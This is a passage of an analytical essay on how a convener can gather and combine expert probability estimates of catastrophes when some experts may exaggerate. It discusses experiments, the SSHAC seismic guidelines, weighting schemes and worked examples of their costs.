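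In one version, eight cores in ten were blue. The chance of a blue core after an orange shell was 4 in 7, so reporters did better by reporting a blue shell instead. Experienced reporters still chose the honest plan 37% of the time. In the other version, six cores in ten were blue, and the chance of a blue core after an orange shell was only 1 in 3. Reporters then did slightly better by being honest, but they chose the honest plan only 49% of the time. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both versions, and 41% were mostly dishonest in both. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Looking into Crystal Balls*, the researchers emphasised how many people told the truth when it was against their interest. In 2022 they emphasised how common misreporting was, though the 2022 figures support both descriptions.

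Reporters in this experiment lied to hide a surprising observation, which made their reports less extreme. Meloso and colleagues point out that if the evaluator trusted the reporter and never saw the core, the reporter would always want to report the more likely colour. Experts are in much the same position when their forecasts of a catastrophe never resolve. An expert who cares about their reputation may therefore understate an unusual fear, so a moderate report isn't necessarily honest.

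Neither experiment tied the decision to a mean, a median or a range, so neither tests the predictions about those rules. But they show that people with the same incentive to lie behave very differently, so a convener can't conclude from an expert's incentive alone that a report is false.

### Experts who sound certain get extra weight

An exaggerated report can also affect how a decision-maker interprets the other experts' reports. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000, and told them what two experts thought of the risk. The researchers used each student's choices to work out the certain loss that the student considered equally bad.

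| What the experts said | Average equivalent loss |
|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said somewhere from 0 to 20% | €221 |
| One said 0% and the other said 20% | €102 |

The midpoint is 10% in every case. Baillon and colleagues infer that when the experts disagreed, students gave extra weight to the one who was certain the loss wouldn't happen. The choices in their second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, were less clear. Those students treated the conflicting reports much like a risk of 10%, and the shared interval like a risk of about 16%. But Baillon and colleagues say that these students' direct estimates of probability support their explanation.

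If a decision-maker forms an overall impression instead of applying a fixed rule, A might therefore gain influence by reporting zero instead of 0.1%. Baillon and colleagues warn that experts may feign certainty for this reason. The students in their study also didn't treat two conflicting reports as equivalent to the interval between them. They considered an interval shared by both experts more than twice as bad as a disagreement with the same range. Their choices were hypothetical, and an official with more time and experience might respond differently.

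### Checks that compare an expert's answers

Several answers from the same expert may show whether the expert is sincere, though a single number can't. For instance, a convener can privately ask each expert for their probability and compare it with the one they give in public. An expert who says 0.5% in private and 5% in public is probably trying to persuade someone. One who says 10% in private and 3% in public seems more likely to fear for their reputation.

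The private figure is informative only if it can't affect the decision and the expert believes this. Otherwise an advocate has the same reason to exaggerate in private. Papers that the expert wrote before the panel existed may be a better comparison, although the expert may have learned something since. An advocate who has publicly argued for 5% for years and gives the same figure in private will pass both checks, even if that figure is exaggerated.

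A convener can also collect reports before explaining how the decision depends on them, then announce the rule and immediately invite revisions. If the regulator uses maxmin with a 4% threshold, a jump from 0.5% to just above 4% is suspicious, since nobody has seen new evidence. Under the midpoint rule, a jump doesn't show that E is an advocate, because common-interest experts exaggerate under that rule too. Some honest experts will also revise their figures because they think harder when a real decision is involved. This method won't catch an advocate who guesses from the start that a high figure is likely to help.

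Coherence checks are harder to pass by accident. Suppose the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic within 30 years, and B reports 5%. Before asking for that figure, the convener asked B about each step of the most likely route and all the other routes combined. The table compares B's honest answers with answers that would fit the false figure of 5%.

| | Honest answers | Answers that fit 5% |
|---|---|---|
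| Someone attempts an attack | 20% | 46% |
| The attacker releases a dangerous enough pathogen, given an attempt | 10% | 23% |
| Containment fails, given a release | 20% | 46% |
| This route as a whole | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| All other routes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest possible total | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its three steps, and the total probability can't exceed the sum of the routes' probabilities. If B answered the questions about the steps honestly, the 5% report is ten times higher than those answers allow. But B could make the answers match the report by multiplying each step's probability by 2.3, and none of the inflated answers would look absurd. If there were questions about more steps, B would need to exaggerate each answer even less.

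B's forecasts over different time horizons can also be compared. If B gives 0.05% for the next three years and 5% for the next 30, the average annual risk must be about 0.017% in the first three years and about 0.19% in the rest, which is about 11 times higher. These forecasts are coherent, and B may expect the necessary technology to spread, but B should be able to explain the increase. The participants most worried about AI in the 2022 tournament showed a similar pattern, which is consistent with both a sincere belief that the danger will come later and a preference for claims that nobody can soon check.

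Sincere people can also give inconsistent answers. Patt describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Over 70% of one group chose a treatment that would certainly save 200 people over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when another group read that 400 people would die under the first treatment, over 70% chose the gamble. Doctors were no more consistent than other people. A convener who finds inconsistent answers should therefore show them to the expert and ask which one they want to change, and why.

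Experts can also say in advance what would change their minds. Mercer did something like this when, according to Patt, he predicted that smaller ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula would break up before the large ones that support the ice sheet. By 1995 the Wordie shelf and part of the Larsen shelf had broken up. This made Mercer harder to dismiss as an alarmist, but it didn't settle whether the ice sheet would collapse. Doake and Vaughan, who reported that the retreat matched his prediction, thought the same process wouldn't reach the two large shelves without another 10°C of warming.

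Bentley's low estimate could be tested the same way. He argued that warming at the surface would take thousands of years to reach the bottom of the ice, where it could affect the flow. He was therefore left with only the chance of a natural collapse, which he assumed happens about once in 100,000 years, or a 0.1% chance per century. Evidence that warming could act faster would undermine his estimate.

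Experts' accounts of how they would respond to future evidence must also be consistent with their present credence. Suppose E puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, thinks a safety test has a 20% chance of failing, and would raise the estimate to 20% if it failed. E must then be prepared to lower the estimate to 7.5% if the test succeeds, because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%. An expert who would raise their estimate after a failure but wouldn't lower it after a success is not treating the test as evidence.

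An advocate can evade this by naming a test that nobody will run for decades, or by promising to change their mind and later finding a reason not to. A sincere expert may have no decisive test to suggest. The 22 people who debated AI risk after the tournament found none.

How much a failed check should count depends on how many sincere experts would also fail it. Suppose one in five experts with high reports is an advocate, and a check catches 60% of advocates but also 20% of sincere experts. Then 43% of those who fail are advocates, compared with 11% of those who pass. A convener who removed everyone who failed would remove more sincere experts than advocates. E could pass every check and still be badly wrong about the risk. B could also pass with enough preparation, and the convener would then be unable to tell B's false 5% from D's sincere one.

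## Set up the panel and report its range

A convener who can't tell B's false 5% from D's sincere 5% can still organise the panel so that the difference matters less. Earthquake engineers have long faced this problem. They have little data on strong earthquakes, so their estimates of the danger to a nuclear plant depend heavily on the judgment of experts, who often disagree.

### How two earthquake studies came to disagree

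In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, separately studied earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the experts within each study gave very different assessments, and the two studies' mean hazards also differed greatly.

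The Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to run such studies. Its main conclusion was that the results differed because of the procedures, not for technical reasons (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*).

One expert's ground-motion model reportedly accounted for much of the mean in the Livermore study. Budnitz and colleagues describe the same problem without naming a study or giving figures. They write that in some studies one expert's indefensibly high probability dominated an equal-weight average, producing a figure that even that expert did not consider representative of the field.

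Suppose four experts put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert. If the fifth says 1 in 10 million instead, the mean is about 1 in 125,000, which is close to the other four estimates. Budnitz and colleagues therefore see little need to reduce the weight of an unusually low estimate. But this advice doesn't apply to a range, because an outlier in either direction sets one end of the range.

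Engineers have used the committee's guidelines in several countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Japan, and the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* on the 1997 report credits the report with substantial contributions to the field. This is good evidence that regulators find the procedure workable, but much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the earthquakes in question are too rare to test them.

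### Choosing the experts and their roles

The guidelines separate the people who argue for a view from those who judge it. A proponent advocates one hypothesis. An evaluator considers all the competing hypotheses, questions their proponents and decides how credible each hypothesis is. A resource expert supplies specialist knowledge, such as the details of a local fault, but doesn't judge the overall hazard.

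Budnitz and colleagues recommend that conveners use experts who have a motive to distort their judgments as proponents rather than ignore them, because their arguments may still be valuable. On a catastrophe panel, B could present the case for precaution and the engineer whose firm would pay for it could present the case against. Neither would report a credence that counts towards the range. The evaluators would hear both and then give their own figures.

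This deals with B only if the convener knows about B's interest. It also gives the convener a lot of power, because they could determine much of the range before anyone reports by classing one side's experts as proponents and the other side's as evaluators. Some of the best-informed people have defended a position for years, and a panel without them may understand the subject less well. A convener can reduce these problems by applying the same disclosure rules to everyone and by letting people with a published view serve as evaluators if they are willing to assess the alternatives.

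Budnitz and colleagues suggest collecting nominations from technical societies, government bodies and the research literature, then selecting experts by written criteria. The criteria for a study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, included professional reputation, enough free time, and willingness to give up the role of proponent and to defend one's judgments in open workshops. A nomination should not guarantee a place, because campaign groups can nominate people too. The convener should fix the panel's size before learning the candidates' views, so that nobody can add members to widen the range.

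The Yucca Mountain study also had written grounds for removing an expert, including repeatedly coming unprepared, behaving with hostility, and advocating a single model to the exclusion of all others. Written grounds make it harder to remove someone merely for an unwelcome opinion. But the last one could apply to a sincere expert who has considered every model and thinks only one is any good. It would be safer to require experts to explain why they reject the alternatives, and let them stay if they can.

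A full panel isn't always worth the expense. The guidelines describe four levels of study, and only the highest uses a panel of evaluators. At the lower levels, one person or team, called the "technical integrator", reads the literature, consults proponents and produces a distribution that represents the wider field. An expert then can't move a bound just by stating a number. But the whole result depends on the integrator's judgment, so Budnitz and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the process and the result.

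### What an expert must provide besides a number

If experts only have to give a number, the convener doesn't have to judge their reasoning, and unpopular views aren't at risk of being excluded. But an expert can then report 90% without defending it.

Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. They mention an expert who assigned a probability of 1 to earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity throughout the north-western United States. A careful selection process can still admit someone like this, and equal weighting on a panel of five would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight.

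Their solution is to ask how common the outlier's opinion is among informed experts in general. If the outlier agrees that only one expert in a hundred would share it, the person combining the reports can give it a weight of 1/100. If E reported 90%, this weight would reduce the panel's mean from 19.5% to 2.8%, below the 4% threshold.

A convener who uses the range can't reduce a report's weight in this way, and has to decide whether to admit it at all.

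The 1997 official guidelines called for representing "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold. The 2018 guidelines refer instead to technically *defensible* interpretations. A view held by one expert in a hundred may count for very little under the older wording, but under the newer wording it can count if the argument for it is good enough. The newer wording suits a range better because the point of keeping a range is to protect minority views.

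Under Budnitz and colleagues' definition of an outlier, the panel's leader and the other members must still judge what is defensible. A majority could therefore exclude a colleague just because they find the argument unpersuasive.

A weaker test is whether other people can examine the argument, even if they disagree with it. The expert would have to state the evidence, the steps from the evidence to the number, and how the number would change if a step were wrong. Budnitz and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody in a discussion treat an argument as understood until every listener can explain it back, whether or not they accept it. They also advise discussing the structure of the problem before the numbers.

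Suppose E puts the chance of a serious design flaw at 50% and the chance that such a flaw leads to a catastrophe at 20%, which gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. To support 90%, E would have to put both at about 95%, and the others could ask what justifies such confidence. But the test does little against B, who could report 5% and repeat D's argument for it. B's report doesn't change the range if D is on the panel, but if D isn't, B can raise the upper end with an argument that passes the test because D believes it.

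This test also disadvantages some honest experts, who recognise danger from long experience but can't break their judgment into steps. The convener could assign someone to help them set out their reasoning, as the committee's facilitators do, before concluding that they have no argument.

### Ways to form the set

The simplest range runs from the lowest to the highest of the reports the convener has admitted. A trimmed range leaves out the same number of reports at each end. Removing one report from each end narrows the panel's honest range from 0.1–10% to 0.5–5%.

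Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, start from the average instead. They consider every weighting of the experts that is close enough to equal weights. If pᵢ is the weight on expert i and there are N experts, the condition is

√[Σ(pᵢ − 1/N)²] ≤ b,

where b is a limit that the decision-maker chooses. With b at zero, only the average remains. With b at its maximum, which is about 0.89 for five experts, the set is the full range. In between, the most weight that any group of m experts can have is

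m/N + b√[m(N − m)/N],

or 1 if that is smaller. With five experts and b = 0.2, one expert can have at most 38% of the weight and two can have at most 62%.

The next table compares these methods, together with a simple cap that allows every weighting in which no expert has more than 30%.

| Method | All honest | E reports 90% | D and E report 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.1–10% | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
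| Trimmed range, one from each end | 0.5–5% | 0.5–5% | 0.5–90% |
| Weights within 0.2 of equal | 1.9–5.2% | 3.7–35.3% | 17.0–56.1% |
| No weight above 30% | 1.3–5.2% | 1.3–29.2% | 9.8–54.7% |

Trimming removes E's exaggerated report, but it would also remove E's honest 10%. It gives no protection if D and E both exaggerate, because the convener removes only one of their reports. Under maxmin, if the convener removes one report from each end, the regulator takes the precaution when at least two experts report more than 4%. Removing two from each end of a five-expert panel leaves only the median, so at least three experts must report more than 4%.

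A single liar can also succeed if another expert's estimate is already above the threshold. On a panel of A, B, C and D, the trimmed range is 0.5–2%, and a maxmin regulator does nothing. If B reports 5%, the range becomes 2–5% and the regulator takes the precaution. Trimming therefore works best against an isolated extreme report. A convener who expects a liar to have allies on the panel would have to trim more and lose more minority views.

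Athanassoglou and Bosetti present their limit partly as a guard against outliers, and it does keep the upper end far below 90%. But it lets E move both ends. With b = 0.2, every permitted weighting that matters here gives E some weight, so E's exaggeration raises the lower end from 1.9% to 3.7%. With b = 0.15, it would raise the lower end from 2.3% to 7.7%, and under the unanimity rule with inaction as the default, the regulator would take the precaution because of E's report alone. With the full range, no single expert can cause that as long as somebody else reports less than 4%.

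The 30% cap avoids this because it allows weightings that leave E out, so one liar has no effect on the lower end.

Both limits on weights blend reports, which also brings back the incentive for common-interest experts to exaggerate. Suppose a maxmin regulator sets the scale of a programme by the upper end of the set. With the full range, E gets a scale that suits 10% by honestly reporting 10%. With b = 0.2, the same report gives an upper end of only 5.2%, and E has to report about 23% to raise it to 10%.

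Athanassoglou and Bosetti acknowledge another problem with a small b. If one expert says that a container holds freezing water and another says that it holds boiling water, a small b leaves only opinions that the water is tepid, even if one of the experts must be right. They advise raising b until each expert's opinion can count on its own, or using a different method. A and E may have this problem if they disagree because they use incompatible models of how the catastrophe could happen.

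Their method is more useful for checking how robust a decision is. They applied it to 14 experts' estimates of how European research spending would affect the cost of solar power in 2030. Doubling the spending was best for a very wide range of values of b and of α, the weight on the worst case. Keeping spending unchanged was best only when both were very high, and a 50% increase was never best. The decision-makers therefore didn't need to agree on exact values. For the panel of A to E, the upper end exceeds 4% once b is above about 0.06, a value that allows one expert at most 25% of the weight. So a maxmin regulator would change the decision after only a small move away from equal weights.

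Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, gives a theoretical reason for using a fixed set of weights. Hill assumes that the decision-maker and the experts all use maxmin and value outcomes alike. The decision-maker must rank one option at least as high as another if every expert does. The decision-maker's value for an option must also depend only on the experts' values for that option. Hill proves that any rule meeting both conditions takes all the weighted averages of the experts' opinions that use weights from some fixed set.

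The full range, the average, and both limits on weights in the table are rules of this kind, so the theorem doesn't help a convener choose between them. The choice of weights represents the decision-maker's confidence in the experts. The theorem also assumes honest preferences and at least three possible states of the world, so it doesn't cover a single yes-or-no question. For two states, Hill gives a counterexample that averages the lowest and highest values the experts place on an option. If the experts have exact credences, this is the same as using the midpoint of the range, so the midpoint meets both of Hill's conditions even though it rewards exaggeration.

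In *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, Basili (2018) reduces the experts' opinions to one point. Each expert gives a lower and an upper limit, and the convener keeps only the probabilities within everyone's limits. Basili then takes the Steiner point, a kind of centre, of what remains. For a single event, this is the midpoint of the shared interval.

For example, three experts might give intervals of 0.1–5%, 1–6% and 2–10%. These overlap from 2% to 5%, so the result is 3.5%. A wide interval excludes few values, so a vague expert has little influence and the expert who claims to be surest has the most. If the third expert raises their lower limit from 2% to 4%, the overlap becomes 4–5%, and the result of 4.5% is enough to justify the precaution.

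If the intervals don't overlap, Basili has the decision-maker ask the experts to revise them. A to E have exact credences that all differ, so they would have to revise before the method could give any answer. Basili lists strategic manipulation and pressure to conform among the weaknesses of existing methods for questioning experts, but asking experts to revise until their intervals overlap also seems likely to create pressure to conform. This method is therefore a poor choice for a convener who wants to protect minority opinion.

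None of these methods stops both kinds of advocate while keeping every sincere view. If the argument test has already removed unsupported reports, the full range is the easiest to defend, because further trimming would mostly remove people who have given reasons.

### What to publish

Budnitz and colleagues want decision-makers to see the full uncertainty and not just an average. They also want readers to see each expert's original distribution and reasons when someone combines the opinions by judgment instead of by formula. For a catastrophe panel, this means publishing every report with its argument and giving the median alongside the range. The median alone would hide E's report, and readers couldn't tell from the range alone that three of the five experts favour inaction.

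The convener can also show which option each figure supports, and how far the upper end depends on particular people.

| Figure | Value | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest report | 0.1% | Inaction |
| Median | 2% | Inaction |
| Highest report | 10% | Precaution |
| Highest report without E | 5% | Precaution |
| Highest report without D and E | 2% | Inaction |

A maxmin regulator's decision therefore depends on D and E jointly, and it is the same whether E exaggerates or is honest. If only D were above the threshold, removing D would change the decision, and the regulator would know to examine D's argument with particular care. This check takes little effort and doesn't require accusing any expert of lying.

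Budnitz and colleagues also ask each evaluator for their own view and for what they think the informed community as a whole would say. An expert can then defend an unusual figure while admitting that it is unusual. The answers might show that E expects few colleagues to agree, or that E believes many colleagues outside the panel share the worry. E could lie about the community's view too, but readers could compare that answer with the literature.

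Publishing names makes experts accountable for weak arguments, but it may discourage them from admitting an unusual fear. A convener could name the panel's members and publish the reports without saying who wrote which, though colleagues may recognise an argument. Experts should finalise their reports before the convener publishes the table, because an advocate who sees which bound matters knows how far to move it. Later panels will have seen the table, so this protection is temporary.

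### The lone expert who is right

The main objection to these safeguards is that each can also exclude a lone expert who is right. Trimming removes the highest report whatever the reason for it. An argument test can reject someone whose reasoning is ahead of the field, and checks for signs of exaggeration also flag sincere experts. A convener can't avoid this risk entirely, but can compare the harm of excluding a correct expert with the harm of false alarms.

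Suppose that on each of 100 panels, four experts put a risk at 1% and a fifth reports 10%. The fifth expert is right on 20 of the panels. On the other 80, the risk is 1% and the fifth expert is either lying or mistaken. As before, the precaution costs 4 and prevents a loss of 100.

If a maxmin regulator keeps every report, it always takes the precaution, at a total cost of 400. If it drops every lone report, it never takes the precaution, and the expected losses are 10 on each of the 20 panels where the warning was right and 1 on each of the other 80, or 280 in total. Dropping lone reports gives the lower total here, but it leaves people exposed on all of those 20 panels.

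Suppose an argument test passes 90% of the correct warnings and 30% of the wrong ones. The regulator takes the precaution on 42 panels, which costs 168. The expected loss on the other panels is 76, so the total is 244. The table also shows what happens if the catastrophe is three times as bad, and if the test passes only 70% of the correct warnings.

| Treatment of the lone report | Total if the loss is 100 | Total if the loss is 300 |
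|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 400 | 400 |
| Drop all | 280 | 840 |
| Test that passes 90% of correct warnings | 244 | 396 |
| Test that passes 70% of correct warnings | 268 | 500 |

When the loss is 100, either test is better than keeping or dropping all the lone reports. When it is 300, the better test is only slightly better than keeping them all, and the worse one does considerably more harm than good. Dropping them all is better than keeping them all only if fewer than a third are right when the loss is 100, or fewer than about 4% when it is 300.

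These proportions are invented, and a real convener would have to guess them. But they suggest that a convener should need stronger grounds to exclude a warning as the possible loss grows. If the catastrophe would be severe and the precaution is cheap, a convener should tolerate many false alarms before adopting a rule that often rejects correct warnings. When the precaution is expensive or dangerous, false alarms do more harm and the case for a demanding test is stronger.

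The convener can also make exclusion less final. Budnitz and colleagues say that an expert whose position seems unrepresentative should have every opportunity to defend it before the other experts and the reviewers. If the convener still excludes the report from the range, it can publish the number, the argument and its reasons for the exclusion separately, and agree to reconsider if specified evidence appears. Reconsidering won't help if the catastrophe comes before that evidence does, so where waiting is dangerous, the convener should admit a doubtful argument and show the regulator how much the decision depends on it.
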